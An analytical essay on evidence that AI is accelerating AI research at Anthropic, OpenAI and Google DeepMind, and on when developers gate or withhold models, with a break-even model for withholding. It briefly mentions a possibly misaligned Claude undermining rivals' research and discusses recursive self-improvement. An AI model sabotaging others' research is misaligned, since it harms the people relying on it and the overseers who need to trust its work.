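The number had first appeared in the model's system card, with almost no explanation. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that readers could not tell what it meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates several meanings of "four times as productive". The strongest, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration, is that AI helps as much as if every employee worked without it but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.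 A weaker sense is that AI helps as much as quadrupling the staff. Four people usually get less done in one hour than one person does in four, because they have to coordinate and some steps depend on earlier ones.

The claim that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI is even weaker. People choose different work when AI makes some tasks easier, as with the 800 fixes. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by asking staff about projects they would have worked on regardless, but respondents may have counted other projects too. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration was about 1.55. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

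Even a genuine fourfold acceleration of labour would not make AI progress four times as fast. Researchers need compute for their experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt estimates the pace of algorithmic progress, relative to the pace without AI, with this formula:

(labour acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

If labour speeds up fourfold and compute stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to growth in training compute, which the extra labour does not affect. Overall progress is then roughly 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

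The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent on labour | Pace of progress if labour is 1.55 times as fast | Pace of progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Labour acceleration needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.70 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

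Anthropic had written that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed, or about 40-fold. In Greenblatt's formula, that requires a labour exponent of about 0.25, just below the range he considers plausible. Anthropic may think compute limits research more than Greenblatt thinks it does. Or it may never have thought of the fourfold figure as serial acceleration, in which case the survey provides no clear input for this kind of calculation.

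Other surveys also suggest that people report larger gains in speed than in value. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and a change of three times in their speed. In a review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) criticized the sample size and framing, and said that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

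A randomised trial would avoid much of this, but trials have become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025, and began a larger trial with newer tools that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to understate the gain. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. The early 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to late 2026, and no equally rigorous result has replaced it.

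### Agents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agent time can include a whole night spent on a task that fails.

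Task outcomes are more useful evidence. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Each researcher also ran more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown greatly, so the agents don't account for all of the increase. A smaller sign of change is that fewer researchers came to several teams' office hours for help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding office hours.

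OpenAI updated its figures in November. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers agent use, staff opinion, code, experiments and the company's own capability index. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, The Rundown AI reports. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks had changed. Researchers may have become better at choosing work that suits agents, which is useful but does not mean that agents would do equally well on other work.

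Results also differed greatly by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). An average success rate hides this difference, and a project that needs both kinds of work would still depend on people for most of the inference code.

OpenAI also asked 101 people, hypothetically, how much of their team they would give up for access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of headcount for three months of access. If respondents would consider the two options equally good at that point, 60% of the team with agents is as productive as the whole team without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. This is a gain in Greenblatt's weaker sense, in which AI substitutes for additional staff. Interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited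 people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. The steady rate overall is evidence against using the share of code that AI writes to measure acceleration.

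In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, meaning that AI was helping to build its successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if the gains were very recent, since a model finished in October depends on research done months earlier. They could also be true if AI had become essential to research without yet speeding it up beyond the old trend. An index score is better evidence of acceleration than a remark in an interview, but DeepMind's October result may already be out of date.

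### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on pace is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

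The estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Analysts estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty from the pattern of scores, which puts models on a common scale even if they took different tests. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the technical notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then compare the slopes.

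METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At face value, this means Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. But the interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the rate had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

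When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the old trend look slower than it was and the 1.9 estimate too high. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the combined data would be misleading. Since DeepMind's index has stayed steady, it is also possible that Anthropic really has accelerated more than some of its competitors. The published data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

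AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower finding concerns benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. AI agents do best at such tasks, so research made up of them may speed up sooner than research with vaguer goals. Measurement is also becoming harder, because the best models now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the same difficulty in METR's tests of public models.

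Two straight lines also cannot show whether progress is still speeding up, because they give only one speed before the break and one after it. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the speed to keep rising, and detecting that would take data from more models over a longer period.

### Why unreleased models change the trend

Outsiders who use only public models can reach a different conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public scores are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and much the same rate of progress before and after it. Such a jump could come from one unusually successful training run, so it would not mean that research had become permanently faster.

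METR's graph also includes several internal models, whose scores are too high to fit a one-time jump followed by a return to the old slope. According to Mowshowitz, including the most recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models strongly affect the estimate because there are few data points after October 2025.

A series based on public models also records progress later than it happens. If every model reached the public three months after staff began to use it, the public line would shift to the right but keep the same slope as the internal one. The slopes diverge when the delay grows or when the company never releases some models. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, so a new delay of three months would lower the latest public score by about seven points. That could hide much of an acceleration that began a year ago.

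dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones. Each pair is probably two versions of the same underlying model, so the internal models add less information than separate models would. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. If that is what happened, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's central estimate, and part of the past year's gain came from a single jump.

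### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A faster trend does not by itself show that AI is speeding up research. In April 2024, the best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise almost twice as fast, according to Epoch AI. AI agents did very little research then. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration about as large as the one METR measured. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent speed-up comes on top of most of that earlier one.

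METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so even the lower figure is at the top of his range.

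Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, calculated how much research labour would have to speed up for the pace of AI progress to double. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally to algorithmic progress, the required labour acceleration is the square of that number, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so maintaining the pace takes more labour each month. Cotra therefore estimates that the labour acceleration required today is about 10.

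Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This agreement is weak evidence because the earlier report of four times was probably too high, and these reports may share the same bias. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". Researchers can work ten times as fast overall only if the tasks AI does not speed up used to take less than a tenth of their time. AI might speed up the most important work with people steering it, but a speedup this large is still hard to believe without more direct evidence.

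The calculation is also very sensitive to the estimate of progress. METR's two estimates are that progress is 1.4 times and 1.9 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, which leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the lower estimate implies that researchers work about 2.4 times as fast, and the higher one about 4.7 times.

METR relied on better evidence than it could publish. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next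 year, but readers cannot check this finding without the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's public statements had already been less informative than its private ones. In August it said, accurately, that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

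METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain how to put it together.

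## What counts as gating, tested on real releases

METR's graph includes Anthropic models that the public has never used. Some may be finished systems that the company decided not to release, while others may be early versions or experiments that no customer would want. Only holding back a usable system counts as gating, and outsiders often can't tell whether a model was usable. The best evidence comes from cases where the developer published what it restricted and why.

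### Four questions about access

A developer gates a system when it could let more people use it, or let them do more with it, and decides not to. It can restrict who gets access, to which version, for what uses and for how long, and these limits can vary independently. For example, Anthropic lets only vetted people and organisations use Mythos 5.1 directly, but it offers every customer on its Enterprise plan Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 only to scan code for flaws.

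A developer that spends six weeks on ordinary testing and then sells the model to everyone has delayed the release but hasn't gated it. The delay becomes gating if the developer keeps the model internal even after it passes its tests, or if it chooses a small group to use the model first and decides who gets access next based on their experience.

A shortage of computing power isn't gating either. The two-week limit on Fable 5 in flat-fee subscriptions affected what people paid but didn't exclude anyone willing to pay for their use, because Anthropic gave customers on usage-based plans full access from the first day. It is harder to tell whether a company is gating when it uses all its chips to run its own research agents and has none left for customers. A reasonable test is whether the company would turn away a customer who offered to pay the full cost.

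Some systems stay inside the company because nobody finishes them as products. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but that the public would not get for months. The paper presents the model as hidden capability, but it might also have been an experiment that needed much more work before customers could use it. The paper also mentions Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and offers only to its own engineers. It might reveal confidential code to outsiders, so Google would have a reason to keep it internal even if it did nothing for AI research.

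Developers have five main motives for restricting a finished system. They may fear that people will misuse it, or want to learn from a small group of users before releasing it more widely. They may want to deny rivals a useful tool. They may worry about security, since each additional user could copy the model's abilities. Or the system may cost so much to run that they prefer to use the chips for something else.

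One restriction can serve several of these motives, and a company is likely to emphasise the one that sounds best. Comparing the stated reason with what the restriction covers and when it ends helps show whether they match. A restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks should cover hacking and loosen as safeguards improve, while one meant to limit competition should cover whatever helps rivals and last as long as the company's advantage does. Delaney and Acharya expected competition to become a more important motive as models learned to do research.

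The table applies the four questions to five systems.

| System | Who had access | Version | Uses | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Everyone for the small versions, selected partners for the larger ones | Four sizes, smallest first | Unrestricted once public | Nine months until the full model was public |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's staff, outside testers and a few companies | Successive versions during development | Testing and building products | About seven months |
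| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff and selected organisations | Full model | Any work for staff, defensive security for partners | Never public; a comparable model followed after three and a half months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | Full model with some safeguards lifted | Mainly cyber defence at first | No end date |
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone | Same model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards | Most uses, with a weaker model answering in restricted areas | Some limits loosened within three months |

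### GPT-2 and GPT-4

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the best-known early example of staged release. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI at first published only a version with 124 million. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI explained that people could use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, outside researchers had built their own copy.

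OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was clearly gating, since the model worked and OpenAI could have published it at once. The stated motive was concern about misuse, and OpenAI also wanted to try out staged release as a practice that other developers might adopt. The ability to accelerate AI research was irrelevant, because GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs but couldn't carry out an experiment.

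OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. At launch, it said it had spent six months aligning the model, which means making it behave as intended. More than 50 outside experts tested it. Most of this was ordinary delay, because the model was still changing and OpenAI opened it to paying customers soon after the work ended. Towards the end, though, some companies had access before the public. Several built products on GPT-4 before the launch, and Microsoft was already using it in Bing in February.

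OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) gives "acceleration risk" as one reason for the months of safety work that delayed the release. By this OpenAI meant that a release might make rivals hurry and lower their safety standards. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch could affect this risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it. As far as OpenAI's documents show, GPT-4's own ability to accelerate research played no part in the delay.

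OpenAI also refused to publish the model's size, training compute and training method, citing both competition and safety. The definition of gating used here covers only access to the system, so withholding these details doesn't count. A company can sell a model to everyone without explaining how to build it, or publish its method without releasing the model.

### Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was well past the experimental stage, since Anthropic's staff and partners used it for real work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it didn't offer commercially. Anthropic announced no date for a general release, but said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

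The cyber risk was real. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives known crashes in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and has to turn one into an attack that can read and copy a secret file. The test leaves out some of the browser's other defences, so it is easier than attacking a real user. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic later released to the public.

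Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026) reports that some critics still saw a business strategy in Anthropic's warnings, which came as it prepared to sell shares. Announcing a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but the timing of the next release fits the cyber explanation better than a plan to keep the model from rivals. Anthropic improved its classifiers and then offered a comparable model to everyone less than three months after the announcement, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. A company whose main aim was to protect a research advantage would have had good reason to wait longer.

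Cost may also have contributed, though Anthropic did not give it as a reason. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so the earlier model was probably expensive to run. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes access only for a consortium of technology companies, which needs far fewer chips than the general public.

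Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly for fear of cyberattacks, but the restriction also gave it an advantage in AI research, whether or not it wanted one. From February to June, its researchers had a model that competitors couldn't buy and that partners weren't allowed to use for their own research. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic also withheld the details of the research advances behind the model because they were "research-sensitive", meaning that other developers could learn from them.

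### One model with two sets of rules

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in the software around them and in who can open an account. On Fable 5, a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic for signs of offensive hacking. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second AI model, and the two together determine whether to block the request. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

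The public therefore got nearly all of the new model's improvement over Opus 4.8 in some areas and almost none of it in others. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest subset of FrontierCode, a set of difficult programming tasks, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 gave most of the answers. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

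Anthropic made the limits broad so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and it has since loosened some of them. In August it narrowed the biology limits, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable. Anthropic said it would close that gap by vetting researchers. In September it let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. One would expect these changes if the limits were meant to prevent misuse. The cyber and biology limits were not based on the ability to accelerate AI research, and they did not restrict most programming and machine-learning work.

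Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that the US government ordered the suspension of both models in June, so the suspension was not gating in the sense used here. But even before the suspension, Anthropic did not have sole control over who could use Mythos 5. The company launched it "in collaboration with the US government" and planned to consult the government about adding more users. After the suspension, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval.

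### Limits on building rival AI

Fable 5 also came with a restriction aimed directly at AI development. Anthropic left it out of the launch announcement, which listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas its classifiers covered. The restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card of June 9. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the passage the next day.

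The limits covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for spreading a training run over many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and the user would not know. Anthropic said it could do this by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction with "steering vectors", or applying a small set of additional trained weights. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

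Anthropic introduced the measure "in light of the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical limit would work against developers willing to break those terms.

Many AI researchers objected to both the restriction and its secrecy. They could no longer be sure whether a poor answer was a genuine failure or a result of the restriction. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that it strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

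Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic's policy contradicted the company's stated concern. He said a company that wants to slow recursive self-improvement should stop using its own leading model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then not advance, "by definition", and no single company would gain too much power. Anthropic had done the opposite. The full text in Willison (2026) shows that Howard did not want a slowdown himself.

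Howard is right about the asymmetry. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and the company drew examples for the system card from 886 of their everyday uses. A limit that applies to everyone except the leader can't do much to slow the leader. But his alternative would stop the frontier from advancing only until a rival used the model to catch up. The rival could then move ahead, and the frontier would stop again only if the rival accepted the same rule.

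Anthropic changed the policy almost at once. On June 10, it told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that developers using its API would receive a reason for the refusal. Willison (2026) quotes the company's fuller explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. Hidden limits could be narrower and would wrongly affect very few requests, so Anthropic could ship the model sooner. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

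Anthropic kept the restriction itself. The revised system card of June 11 gives the same examples of restricted work but omits the 0.03% estimate and the sentence about models accelerating their own development. In it, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up AI development in general, though it is uncertain how severe the risk is. It is particularly concerned, as it also said in the first version, that other developers might build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". This concern is consistent with exempting its own staff only if Anthropic's safeguards are better than its rivals'.

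The restriction was still in force in September. Anthropic says on a help page that it charges for requests it blocks as frontier LLM development, even if the model has produced no answer, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says this category has among the fewest false alarms. The charge still appears in a later copy of the page.

It is less clear whether the limit ever applied to Mythos 5. In the launch announcement, Anthropic says only that it lifted safeguards "in some areas" for that model. But according to Anthropic's developer documentation, Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers that can refuse requests on Fable 5. If so, only the terms of service and the conditions of the partner programme stopped Mythos 5 customers from using it to build rival models.

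The practical effect on a rival is also uncertain, because Opus 4.8 is good at this kind of work too. In Anthropic's test of making the training code for a small model run faster, Mythos 5 averaged a 70-fold speed-up and Opus 4.8 averaged 33-fold. Much of that difference arose because Opus 4.8 stopped after one round of improvements. The older Opus 4.7 reached 51-fold. A competitor that lost access to Fable 5 for such tasks would therefore still have help, though weaker.

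The ability to accelerate AI research was a reason for the restriction in this case, but not the only one. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic calls the first version of the restriction "competitive use safeguards", and it continued the restriction partly because its terms prohibit building competing models. It also counted the limits as protection against a misaligned Claude, since a model that rivals don't rely on has fewer chances to undermine their research. Anthropic had both competitive and safety reasons for the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy which mattered more.

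This restriction differed from withholding a self-improving system in two ways. It covered only particular uses, so a rival's engineers could still use Fable 5 for everything else. Anthropic also imposed it while judging that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its research, which suggests that a developer may start to gate research ability long before the gains become explosive. Anthropic may not have needed a separate limit in April, because the restriction on Mythos Preview already prevented rivals from using that model to develop AI.

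### How many months ahead the internal models are

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability, on a given date, between a developer's best internal system and the best one the public can use. People usually express it in months, but they can calculate it in two ways.

One way to measure gating is to count the time between internal use and public release. GPT-4 was released about seven months after its training ended. For models of the Mythos class, the gap was 105 days, from the start of wide internal use on February 24 to the release of Fable 5 on June 9. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview gives two months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Its system card gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the finished version can't have existed for much more than three months before release, although staff may have used earlier versions.

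These few cases don't show developers keeping models to themselves for longer now that the models are more useful for research. But the cases come from two companies and include only models that were eventually released or had a close public successor. A model that a company never releases has no release delay to measure, so an average of delays would leave it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal system called "Model 2" in August and had no plans to release it. This could be gating, or an experiment that was never meant for customers.

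The other method converts the difference in test scores into months of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye from Anthropic's capability graph that Mythos Preview is about 8 points above Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model when the company announced Mythos Preview in April. That gap equals about six months of progress at the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, but only a little over three months at the faster rate of 28.8 points a year, which Anthropic calculated by including Mythos Preview. The article's figure of 8.6 months comes from applying a still steeper estimate of recent growth to the two months between the models. The result therefore depends heavily on the rate used, and a period of acceleration makes the same gap look shorter.

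The scores are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, which is about as wide as the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Comparing two models on the same tests should cancel out some of this error, but a difference of a month or two would still be very hard to detect. Anthropic also recalculates every score when it adds new models, so readers can't safely compare scores from different reports.

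The size of the gap depends on the ability. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the public had almost the same programming ability as Mythos 5 customers, but was a full model generation behind in writing software exploits. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant gap is in AI research, which is also the gap the public has the least information about. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully open about its internal measures of research acceleration "for competitive reasons", and it redacted much of what METR learned about them. AI research ability is also the hardest to judge from public models, because an older model may answer a request for help building a frontier model.

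## When withholding a system is worth more than selling it

Anthropic stops other developers from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, but sells them the model for almost everything else. Under the usual argument about self-improving AI, a company would go further and keep the whole system to itself. Delaney and Acharya make this argument by asking, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?"

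The full argument has three premises:

1. The system speeds up AI research a great deal.
2. Rivals with access to it would speed up too.
3. Denying them that speed-up is worth more to the developer than the sales it gives up.

If all three premises are true, a developer that cares only about its own position will keep the system to itself. But people who make this argument often rely too heavily on the first premise. A company that sells access to a system can still use it for its own research, so the speed-up inside the company is not a gain from withholding, however large it is. The only gains from withholding are that rivals make less progress and that the company keeps any computing power customers would have used.

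### The break-even point

A simple example, with made-up numbers, shows what the argument needs. Suppose that access would make rivals h times as fast. In one month they would make h months of progress at their old pace, but without access they make only one. Each month of withholding therefore denies them h − 1 months of progress. Call the value of one extra month of lead v, and the monthly profit that the developer loses by not selling m. Withholding pays when:

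(h − 1) × v + value of freed computing power > m

This comparison leaves out computing power for now. If access would make rivals 10% faster, the developer has to withhold the system for ten months to gain one month of lead, so withholding is worth more than selling only if v is more than ten times m. If access would double rivals' speed, v only has to be more than m.

| Rivals' speed with access (h) | Progress denied by six months of withholding | Withholding pays if v is above |
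|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6 months | 10m |
| 1.3 | 1.8 months | 3.3m |
| 2 | 6 months | m |
| 5 | 24 months | 0.25m |

The same formula can be used to estimate when a developer should stop withholding. Rivals improve their own tools, so h falls over time. Suppose v is five times m, so that withholding pays as long as h is above 1.2. If h starts at 1.3 and falls by 0.05 a month, the developer should release the system after two months. Withholding it for years would pay only if rivals couldn't close the developer's lead in research tools or if each month had a very high value.

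### How much faster rivals would become

The value of h depends on how much better the withheld system is than the best one rivals can already use, so a system that doubles the speed of its owner's research does not make h equal to 2. METR's central estimate implies that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If a rival's own models already made its progress 1.5 times as fast, and Anthropic's would raise that to 1.7 times, h would be only about 1.13.

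Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, which allows a rough estimate. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues calculated, an 8-point gain doubles a researcher's output. Under Greenblatt's formula, which accounts for limited compute, overall progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast. At 4% per point, which fits METR's survey better, it becomes about 1.13 times as fast. With h in this range, a month of lead has to be worth roughly three to eight times the lost monthly profit for withholding to be worthwhile. A rival that already had a model better than Opus 4.6 would have gained less from Mythos Preview.

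AI developers want to use their rivals' tools. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using the coding agent Claude Code in the run-up to GPT-5's launch, according to *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. This is good evidence that the staff found Claude Code useful, but it doesn't show how much slower they were without it.

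Access also has a drawback for the rival, which must send its code to a competitor's servers. Anthropic keeps traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. A frontier developer might accept that for routine programming but not for its most valuable training methods, in which case the model would speed up only part of its research. A rival that is short of chips for experiments would also gain less from extra AI labour. So the second premise is true, but the speed-up in it is usually much smaller than the one in the first.

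### What a month of lead is worth

A lead in AI research tools might be especially valuable because it can spread to every market, while an ordinary product advantage stays in one. The essay on internal model transparency gives an example. Suppose that Google DeepMind's model is excellent at science but mediocre at coding, while Anthropic's is the best at coding. Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake DeepMind in science.

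The value of a month's lead also depends on how fast software improves. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, so a developer that is a month ahead has software about 17% better than its rival's. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so by then a month's lead means software more than four times as good. If returns to research effort are below 1, a month's lead means less as time goes on. The third premise is therefore much more plausible if progress will accelerate by itself. Developers have to guess whether it will, so one that expects an intelligence explosion may withhold a system even if none happens.

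A lead over competitors also matters commercially today. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models having become weaker relative to competitors' models, though some people attribute it to the season.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what selling is worth. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, or about $270 million a month. Operating income understates m because it is calculated after research costs, which Anthropic would go on paying even if it stopped selling. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the compute bill for the half-year at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers.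 Sales therefore brought in at least $13 billion more than the compute used to serve them cost. After other selling costs, a fair round figure for m is $2 billion a month.

Anthropic would not lose all of this by withholding only its newest model, since many customers would go on using the previous one. Suppose, for illustration, that it lost a quarter of it, or $500 million a month. A month of lead would then have to be worth $5 billion if h is 1.1, about $1.7 billion if h is 1.3 and $500 million if h is 2. Tully gives an expected stock market value of $1.8 to $2 trillion, and $5 billion is less than 0.3% of that. An extra month of lead could plausibly raise the value of such a company by 0.3%. But the valuation depends on sales growing quickly, and customers who left for a rival might not return when the model went on sale.

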